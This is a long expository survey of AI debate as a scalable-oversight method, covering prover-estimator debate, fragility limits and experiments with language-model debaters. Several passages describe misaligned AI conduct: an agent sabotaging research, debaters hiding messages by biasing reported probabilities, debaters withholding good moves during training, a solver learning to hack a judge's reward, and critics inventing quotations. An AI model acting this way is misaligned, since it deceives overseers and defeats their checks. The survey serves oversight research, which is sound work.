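If the estimator corrects its estimate from 40% to 100%, the prover is rewarded for the change. If the estimator keeps its doubts, the prover takes the subclaim it doubts more to the judge and is rewarded there. In the last row, the estimator holds that one of the counts may be wrong but never both, so it can keep the overall estimate at 40% while doubting each count by only 30%. This halves the error that the prover can take to the judge, but the judge's verdict has twice the weight, so the estimator gains nothing. It does best to give 100% from the start.

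### Winning without finding the false step

A dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and says that no range contains a prime factor. One range does, but neither side knows which. Under compulsory rebuttal, the honest opponent would have to pick a range, with a one in ten chance of picking the right one.

The estimator does not have to pick out the false subclaim. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so the estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance and each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance. Its estimates must also reflect its belief that exactly one subclaim is false. If it treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would come out true in about 35% of draws, and the prover could gain from the gap between 0% and 35%. The estimator avoids this by adjusting to the earlier draws. If the first subclaim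 came out true, it gives the second a chance of 8/9, and so on up to the tenth, which gets 0% if the other nine all came out true. Barnes and Christiano's rule of answering each question on the assumption that the earlier answers were right served a similar purpose.

The prover must now choose a range and say which way the 90% is wrong. If it says "too low" and the judge examines the range, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. If the prover divides its chosen range into ten again, the estimator can give each part a 99% chance, and the estimator's figures are off by even less in most debates. The prover can gain on average only if it knows something about where the factor lies.

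The prover receives almost no reward for the false answer, but would have received the opening reward for answering "composite". This gives the prover a reason to tell the truth, even though the estimator never identifies a faulty step. The estimator can express doubt as a number without explaining it, and is penalized for that doubt if the argument was sound.

### Stability

The prover's reward can be very small. Suppose an honest argument has ten subclaims, all true, and the answer fails if any one of them is false. An estimator can reject the answer completely by giving each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can then point only to an error of 10 percentage points. If this happens at five successive levels, the error that reaches the judge is one part in 100,000.

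The stability condition limits how fast errors can shrink in this way. An argument is stable with factor $\rho$ if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probabilities of the subclaims shift the probability of the main claim by at most $\rho\epsilon$, whatever correlations the estimator assigns between the subclaims.

For a claim that rests on $q$ true subclaims and fails only when at least $m$ of them are false, the factor is

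$$\rho = \frac{q}{m}.$$

If the estimator gives each of $q$ subclaims at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being false, it expects at most $q\epsilon$ of them to be false, so the chance that $m$ or more are false is at most $q\epsilon/m$. The ratio $\rho = q/m$ is 10 if ten subclaims must all hold, and 2 if the conclusion survives until five of the ten fail. The general form of $\rho$ is called fractional block sensitivity in the mathematics of true-or-false functions.

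The weights of the rounds grow by a factor of $\rho$, so an honest prover can count on a reward of only

$$R = \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With five splits into ten, both arguments have 100,000 leaves. For the robust one, $R$ is 1/64. For the fragile one it is one in a million, which is smaller than the chance of hitting a single false leaf by picking at random. Training on such a faint signal would take an impractical number of debates.

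The condition suits arguments from evidence better than mathematical proofs. Researchers who combine many medical studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds, and would distrust a result that depended on one of them. In a proof, every line has to be correct, so a long proof is fragile in this sense even when it contains no errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose making arguments stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If the pieces are not independent, the vote can approve a false conclusion. For example, ten studies that share the same faulty data provide no more evidence than one. The protocol provides no way to check whether evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish that by other means.

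### The guarantees and their limits

The paper proves one result for honest provers and another for dishonest ones. The *completeness* result says that an honest prover earns at least $R$ on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has. This holds if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. If each of these conditions fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98% of them. The proof generalises the prime-counting example. An estimator that starts out wrong must either correct itself later or be checked by the judge, and either way it loses more than it gained at the start.

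The *soundness* result limits the average reward of a prover that answers only some questions correctly. If the prover is right 60% of the time, some estimator can hold that average to about $0.6R$, plus a small margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. The result does not require stability, and it covers obfuscated arguments. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from making an unstable argument, though an honest prover may lose its reward by making one.

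The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, though not vastly more if each claim has few subclaims. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because the estimator has to cover every combination of true and false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have about a million.

The proof that a suitable estimator exists starts with one that assigns every combination equal probability. Whenever a test built from the prover's moves can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates so that the test fails. A limited number of adjustments is enough, even if the subclaims are intractable. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but training must find one.

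The soundness guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose an estimator says 50% to each of a hundred hard questions, half of which have the answer yes. It is off by 50 points on every question, but a prover that can't tell the questions apart cannot exploit this. The outcome of a single debate is therefore weak evidence about that question. Over many debates, the scores are useful because they reward honest answers more.

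The order in which the two sides choose their strategies also matters. The proof fixes the prover first and then builds an estimator to suit it. This corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy knowing that a follower will choose the best reply. An estimator that gives each range of factors a 90% chance does well against a prover that is only guessing. If the prover later learned to recognise the right range, it could outperform those estimates, and the estimator would have to learn too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover.

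At such an equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly if it can answer the subclaims and has stable arguments. Because $R$ is known in advance, developers could tell from the prover's average score whether training had worked. A prover whose average stays well below $R$ is either giving wrong answers or lacks arguments that meet the conditions.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Judging by the theorems, that seems right. They help an honest system that has a stable argument and can answer every part of it, but nobody has shown how often these conditions hold for the questions people would want to ask. Experts who rely on long experience,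 as in Barnes's physics examples, may have no such argument.

Unlike an opponent in earlier debates, the estimator only produces numbers, so it cannot mention a consideration that the prover left out or explain to the judge what is misleading about a subclaim. The protocol therefore removes the dishonest opponent's independent counter-argument, but also the honest opponent's explanation.

### The protocol in a safety case

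*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines what else would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In the sketch, an AI company gives research tasks to an agent in an offline datacentre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company fears that the agent will sabotage the research, for example with false results, so it uses debate to train the agent to be honest.

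The case rests on four claims.

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of a hypothetical procedure. This procedure expands every possible argument and counter-argument, and simulated human judges decide every branch. Buhl and colleagues assume that it would usually find the truth. A debate follows only one branch, but the protocol's proof is meant to show that the debaters arrive at nearly the same answers as the full procedure.

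Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so the debate reproduces a slightly altered version of the full procedure. The case therefore needs evidence of stability, meaning that slight alterations do not change the answers. Buhl and colleagues included a box for this evidence in their diagram of the argument but left it blank because they were not yet sure how to fill it.

According to the sketch, this gap is not a danger in itself, because the protocol returns no answer to a question whose argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the system less useful but does not produce falsehoods. A company could use the agent safely but might find that it did not answer many important questions. Under the published rules, however, the prover answers every question, and the sign of trouble is a low average score. Withholding the answer to one particular question would take an additional rule.

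The sketch also notes that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a prover could change the meaning of a term between subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a later protocol could combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

They also needed assurance that the debaters would not withhold good moves during training to keep those moves from being reinforced. For instance, an estimator might hide its doubts. They had some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, and concluded that nobody could yet make a strong case of this kind.

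### Winning honestly while conveying something else

All these guarantees concern whether the final answer is right. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, Holland, Zhu and Xue ask what else a debater can do while arguing for a right answer. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater also wants people to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate is not about the cause. From all the sound evidence that the bridge is unsafe, it can choose the items that point towards poor maintenance, and win the debate without giving its opponent anything false to rebut.

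The paper calls this *task-admissible latent optimisation*. A debater pursues a hidden aim, but only through strategies that still win the debate often enough. This can happen whenever there are several good ways to win.

Holland and colleagues analyse it mathematically in doubly-efficient debate. The protocol must tolerate small errors in A's probabilities, because even an honest debater can only estimate them. With $K=1$, the judge upholds a disputed report unless it appears to be off by at least 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A debater can use this tolerance to signal whether a secret fact is true, adding a tiny amount to every probability if it is and subtracting the same amount if it isn't. The debater's chance of winning hardly changes as long as this bias stays below 1/2,400.

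The judge sees the results of the random draws, and the bias slightly changes how often they come out as "yes". Over six million steps that would otherwise be evenly balanced, chance typically moves the share of "yes" results by about 0.02 percentage points, while the largest safe bias moves it by about 0.04. An observer who knows what share to expect can therefore make a good guess at the secret. Until the message is complete, the information grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the bias, so a debater that halves its bias needs four times as many steps to send the same message.

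A debater can also send a message without reporting anything inaccurate. Suppose it has to find one faulty part in a large machine that contains several faulty parts. It can search the left side slightly more often to signal one thing and the right side slightly more often to signal another. Every part it names is faulty, but the part's location carries information.

To limit the biased reports, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a persistent drift as well as to a single step. The opponent can ask the judge to average the errors over a window of recent reports, which mostly cancels random errors but leaves a constant bias. With a window of 256 reports, a debater that uses a bias of 1/2,400 wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased debater with a correct answer still wins at least 60%. The judge has to check the whole window instead of one step, and catching a bias half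 as large takes a window four times as long. The check doesn't address the choice of evidence in the bridge debate if each report is accurate, because then there is no drift to measure.

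## Allowing the objection that an argument is too fragile, 2026

Prover-estimator debate penalises obfuscated arguments only on average over many questions, and its estimator has to adapt to each new prover. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of problems and gives a guarantee for each question. The opponent again chooses which subclaim to examine, but it does so at random and need not know which one is false. It can also win immediately by showing that a small number of errors in the subclaims would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

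Three of the four researchers had already found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate. The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability. It also proves that the corrected condition is a limit on fractional block sensitivity, which the opponent calculates during the debate in the new protocol.

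### The rules

In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent called Alice has finished a social science research project, and a second system called Bob looks for flaws in it. One disputed claim is that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept this claim if most published papers on the subject were sound and supported it. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subanswers, here a majority vote, and on a limit for how fragile an argument may be.

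1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into subquestions and answers each of them. If the agreed rule does not turn her subanswers into her answer, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how fragile her conclusion is. If the result exceeds the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subquestion at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice defends her answer to it in the next round.
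5. After $d$ rounds, the judge decides the remaining question directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of exposing the lie by picking one of the 66 at random. Now suppose she says that only 50 support it. A single wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a 2% chance of picking it, so he objects that the argument is too fragile and wins.

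Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that people could trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaws in it. The new protocol makes this condition a rule of the game and includes a calculation of how long the search takes.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, written $\rho$, measures how thinly errors can be spread among Alice's subanswers while still always making her conclusion wrong. When the errors are spread as thinly as possible, $\rho$ is 1 divided by the chance of error in the subanswer most likely to be wrong. If all $n$ subclaims must hold, one error in a random place is enough, so each subanswer has only a $1/n$ chance of being wrong and $\rho = n$. For the 66 papers, the 17 errors can fall anywhere, so each paper has a 17/66 chance of being wrong and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

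The formal definition uses *sensitive blocks*. A set $B$ of subanswers is a sensitive block if changing all the answers in it would change the conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight $w_B \ge 0$, and

$$\rho = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every subanswer } i.$$

This is a linear program: the quantity to maximise and the constraints are all plain sums. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight $t_i \ge 0$ to each subanswer instead:

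$$\rho = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing and the second as hitting. The first fits in as many sensitive blocks as possible without overloading any subanswer, and the second places a full unit of weight on every block using as little total weight as possible.

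Bob picks subanswer $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, where $t_i$ is its dual weight and $\rho$ is the total weight. If a set of errors overturns the conclusion, their weights sum to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

| Alice's claim | Fewest errors that overturn it | Bob's weights | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 on each of the 66 | About 3.9 |
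| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | Any one of the 50 | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 |
| All $n$ subclaims hold, and all must | Any one | 1 on each | $n$ |

The weights need not be equal. Suppose a drug deserves approval if it is safe and at least two of three trials show that it works. Alice says that it is safe and that all three trials show that it works. One error about safety would overturn her conclusion, and so would two errors about the trials. The best weights are 1 for safety and 1/2 for each trial, so $\rho$ is 2.5. Bob therefore examines safety 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If Alice lied about safety, or about two of the trials, Bob picks a lie 40% of the time. If he chose evenly among the four subclaims, he would pick a lie about safety only 25% of the time.

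*How to Avoid Debate* uses a simpler condition, that errors in any small fraction of the judge's answers don't change the result. If a result survives errors in any tenth of the answers, weighting the answers equally shows that $\rho$ is at most 10. But equal weights would give 4 for the drug, because they ignore the fact that safety matters more than any one trial.

Complexity theorists had long counted how many non-overlapping sets of answers could each overturn a result. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, study the version with fractional weights, which Tal and another group had introduced independently that year. Up to a constant factor, this fractional count equals the average number of answers a checker must look up to catch a wrong result at least half the time. That number is never more than a constant multiple of the number a complete proof needs, and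 it can be far smaller. Proving that a majority of the 99 papers support the assumption requires checking 50 of them, but checking three of Alice's 66 at random exposes a false majority about 60% of the time.

### Why a random choice catches a false answer

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is false. The proof follows the error down the tree.

1. At least one of her subanswers must be wrong, because the agreed rule turns correct subanswers into a correct conclusion.
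2. Correcting all the wrong subanswers would change her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block.
3. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.
4. Alice then has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.

After $d$ rounds, the judge faces a false answer, or Alice has already lost, with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

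For example, suppose every claim rests on 99 subclaims, for three levels. The full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves. If $\rho$ is at most 4 at each split, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. A liar then survives $N$ debates with probability at most $(63/64)^N$, which drops below 1% after 293 debates. In those 293 debates, Alice gives about 87,000 subanswers and the judge decides at most 293 questions. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one verdict from the judge, as Li and colleagues note, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

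An honest Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if she can answer each subquestion correctly and keep each split under the limit. She needs only one way of splitting the question that meets these conditions. So in theory, a single loss proves that her answer was false.

Rejecting Alice after a single loss is too strict for real systems and real judges. If the judge disagrees with an honest Alice at one leaf in a thousand, she has about a 25% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. A practical version would have to count losses, since a liar would lose at least 4.6 of the 293 debates on average, while this honest Alice would lose about 0.3.

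Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. In a single debate, this is strictly true only of Alice. If Bob knew which subanswer was false, he would do better to choose it than to draw at random. The random draw gives Bob a minimum chance of success that Alice cannot reduce, and repetition raises that chance close to certainty.

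Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but their paper contains no training experiments. The guaranteed penalty for lying in one debate is also small. In the three-level example, a lie may reduce Alice's chance of winning only from 100% to 98.4%.

### Obfuscated arguments and the lower bound

In the logical construction that Barnes and Christiano described, each false claim rests on two subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Both must hold for the claim to follow, so $\rho = 2$ and a limit of 4 does not exclude the argument. The detection rate is $2^{-d}$. With ten levels, Bob reaches the false leaf once in 1,024 debates on average and needs 4,714 debates for a 99% chance of finding it, which is more work than checking all 1,024 leaves.

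Lowering the limit on $\rho$ would not help, because it would also exclude every honest argument in which two claims together establish a third. The number of levels alone does not measure the difficulty either. If Alice stated all 1,024 leaves at once, $\rho$ would be 1,024 and Bob could object immediately. If she spreads them over ten levels with $\rho = 2$, he can no longer object, but he still has to search the same number of leaves, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Designers therefore have to limit $\rho^d$ rather than $\rho$ or $d$ separately.

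| Type of argument at every split | Depth | Chance of detection in one debate, at least | Debates for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with two thirds claimed true | 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| Majority, with two thirds claimed true | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 4.8 million |
| Two subclaims, both needed | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 |
| 99 subclaims, all needed | 3 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

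The second row shows how demanding deep arguments are, even when they are robust. The last row applies only if the limit allows such an argument.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn a verdict is to ask for it. Their proof favours the checking side by treating an honest Bob and the judge as one checker, which sees the whole tree at the start and can question Alice freely. It limits only $m$, the number of verdicts the checker obtains.

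Take a true argument with 1,024 leaves, all of which must hold, and a checker that looks at 100 of them. However the checker chooses, there is some leaf that it has less than a 10% chance of examining. If that leaf were false, the conclusion would be false too, but the checker would behave exactly as before unless it examined that leaf. In general, if every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$, some change to the leaves makes the conclusion false while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

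$$\frac{m}{\rho^d}.$$

To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 98% of the $\rho^d$ verdicts. For the ten-level construction, that is at least 1,004 of the 1,024 leaves.

The bound applies to each tree, not only the hardest ones, so Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. They assume, though, that every leaf contains a different question. If they all contained the same question, a single verdict would decide every leaf.

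### A doubt about structure

Before the fragility rule, judges had no good way to treat a debater who answered an obfuscated argument by saying only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The rule accepts this objection only when $\rho$ is above the limit. Bob cannot raise $\rho$ by sounding more doubtful, because it depends only on Alice's subanswers and the agreed combining rule.

The objection is close to Pollock's undercutting defeater, because it attacks the support for the conclusion and not the conclusion itself. But a debater who raises it does not claim that any particular premise or inference is wrong.

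Either side can prove its point about fragility by calculation. Bob shows that an argument is too fragile by listing sensitive blocks with permitted weights that add up to more than the limit. For the 50 papers, these are 50 blocks of one paper each. Alice shows that an argument is robust enough by listing weights that cover every block and add up to no more than the limit. A dispute about fragility therefore need not start a new chain of objections. The calculation may still be hard, because ten subclaims can form up to 1,023 blocks, and 99 can form far too many to list. A short formula replaces the list when the rule is regular, such as a majority vote.

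These rules do not allow independent counter-arguments. Suppose Player 2, who believes or pretends that 2+2 is 5, takes Bob's role against the argument that 2+2 is 4. That argument has three claims, all of which must hold, so $\rho$ is 3. If the limit on $\rho$ is 4, Player 2 cannot object that the argument is too fragile and must pick one of the three claims, all of which the judge can check. Player 2 has no turn to present a case for 5. If Player 2 takes Alice's role instead, it must reach, within $d$ rounds, a claim the judge can decide, and its endless series of sums never reaches one.

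A successful fragility objection is not evidence for the opposite answer. When one succeeds, García and Simari's system would return "undecided", but here Alice loses. Training her on single debates could therefore reward dishonesty. When the true answer has only fragile arguments, she always loses by giving it, but she might win 98.4% of three-level debates by giving a false answer with a robust-looking argument. To avoid this, designers would have to let her decline to answer or base her reward on a long series of debates, in which the false answer would almost certainly fail too.

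### True claims with only fragile arguments

Under this protocol, Alice cannot defend a true claim if she knows only fragile arguments for it, such as a long mathematical proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate for less exact evidence. This would work if important questions divided neatly into precise parts and parts with plenty of overlapping evidence, but the paper describes that division only as an optimistic hope.

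The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out did not fit that division, since they were both inexact and fragile. Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving in 2025, Barnes conceded that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also thought it was easy to find things that a system knows but has no short, robust argument for. One of Christiano's examples is a system that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations.

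*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it does not lower $\rho$ for a chain of reasoning. Suppose all ten lines of an argument must hold and three people vote on each line. Two wrong votes on the same line overturn the conclusion, so the best weights are 1/2 on each of the 30 votes. $\rho$ is then 15, compared with 10 without voting. Redundancy lowers $\rho$ only if the conclusion can still hold when whole lines of evidence are lost.

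The protocol also doesn't account for how easily the debaters could find a flaw. The honest and dishonest arguments about RSA-2048 each rest on two claims that must both hold, so both have $\rho = 2$ and Bob treats them alike. But the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to quickly spot a false lemma in the honest proof, whereas neither can say which range contains the factor. In the same reply, Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish these cases and so accept large, fragile arguments when the debaters would know where any flaw was.

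Li and colleagues similarly leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve problems, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what Alice can compute. Bob can often solve the same problems as Alice, but their setup only requires him to understand the structure of an argument.

Another way past the lower bound would be to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The classic theorems about checking a single system rely on the details of the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, one query is enough when the source of answers follows a low-degree polynomial, a formula so constrained that changing its value at one point changes it at most others. A database can be put in this form, and the researchers see this case as a first step towards sources of answers that a simple machine learning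 model could learn.

Experiments would have to answer the separate question of how often robust arguments exist. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the debate would depend on which proof was more natural or clear. Pfau was not sure what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

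## Tests of debate and repeated critique with language models, 2023 to 2026

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can only challenge Alice's argument. Language models have mostly debated under looser rules. In free-form debate, two debaters exchange short speeches over multiple rounds, and each decides how much of a speech to devote to the opponent's argument. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

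Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. If judges do better with debate, the opponent probably helped.

### Debates about a hidden text

In early experiments, the debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit.

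Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate raised judge models' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Some of this gain probably came from debaters quoting the hidden passage, since the gain shrinks when judges can read the whole passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

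These experiments encouraged rebuttal without enforcing it. Michael and colleagues told their AI debaters to highlight the opponent's flaws. In their prompts, Khan and colleagues advised debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's criticisms after that. A debater who followed this advice would build a chain of defeaters, but the advice was for planning speeches, and debaters could win without following it. In experiments that Anthropic (2023) described, the judge read one continuous transcript with no tree and no single disputed point. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but it also expected that some questions would then take enormous resources to resolve or even be impossible to resolve.

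### Removing the rebuttal

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether the later speeches matter. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. They then write two rounds of speeches. In each round they write at the same time, so neither can answer the other's speech until the second round. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

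The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything cannot score above 50%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
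| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge. In transcripts that ended in a correct verdict, judges in the pairs that benefited nearly always checked the solution themselves, whereas the judge gpt-oss-20B did so in at least 67% of consultancies but at most 31% of debates. When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

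The critic's first message accounted for the entire gain, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges' verdicts after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening matched their verdicts after seeing the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time.

This is only weak evidence against longer chains of objections. The critic could agree with the proposer, which left nothing to rebut. Critics also erred mostly by approving wrong solutions and rarely by inventing faults, while a proposer's reply is most useful when the critic has made a false objection that the judge might believe.

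The benefit also depends on the models. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful improvement over consultancy when GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, or Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of the research, adds a mathematics test and concludes that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

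The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had no strong opinions before the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who did, using ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For instance, a judge might have believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated whether American policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for such aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time.

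About half the judges began with a correct general belief and half with a false one. Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Weighted voting among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

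Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though not by a statistically significant amount. These judges knew much more about the topics than the human judges did, so they made fewer errors for the debate to correct.

Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning that matched its assigned position. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. The requirement keeps a debater from changing its case but doesn't make it respond to its opponent.

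Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed. Whether lies are harder to defend therefore seems to depend partly on which models are judging.

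### Training a critic to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters instead of only prompting them. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

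In the baseline, a solver trained without a critic soon learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A solver trained with a critic did not learn to exploit the judge this way, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

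Kenton and colleagues then added a rebuttal turn, in which the solver could answer the critic. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, this did not help. They also tried a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. With this judge, both the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability were highest with the rebuttal, lower with only a critic, and lowest with neither. The rebuttal raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

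The transcripts suggest why. With a weak judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution and false claims that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed these pseudo-defeaters. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But the solver also used capital letters, bold text and accusations, so some of its advantage may have come from rhetoric.

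A reply to a criticism helps a judge when the criticism is false and the judge cannot see this alone. Training a critic to win makes false criticism more likely. This may explain why rebuttals helped here but not in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, whose untrained critics seldom invented faults.

No experiment seems to have compared required with optional rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues removed replies, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a reply, but neither group varied what a debater had to say in its reply. A fair comparison would keep the number and length of speeches fixed and change only whether each speech must dispute a particular step.

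Instructions alone might not be enough for that comparison. One of the critic's prompts told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, while the other told it to present the strongest case against the solution. After training, critics were equally adversarial with either prompt, because they earned points only for a verdict against the solver. An instruction to answer the opponent would probably lose its effect too, unless the scoring enforced it.

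Scoring in this experiment also differs from scoring in debate theory. The judge decides whether the final answer is right, so a critic can find a real mistake in the reasoning and still lose. If the judge accepts the objection, it must work out the correct answer itself, which is harder than checking the disputed step.

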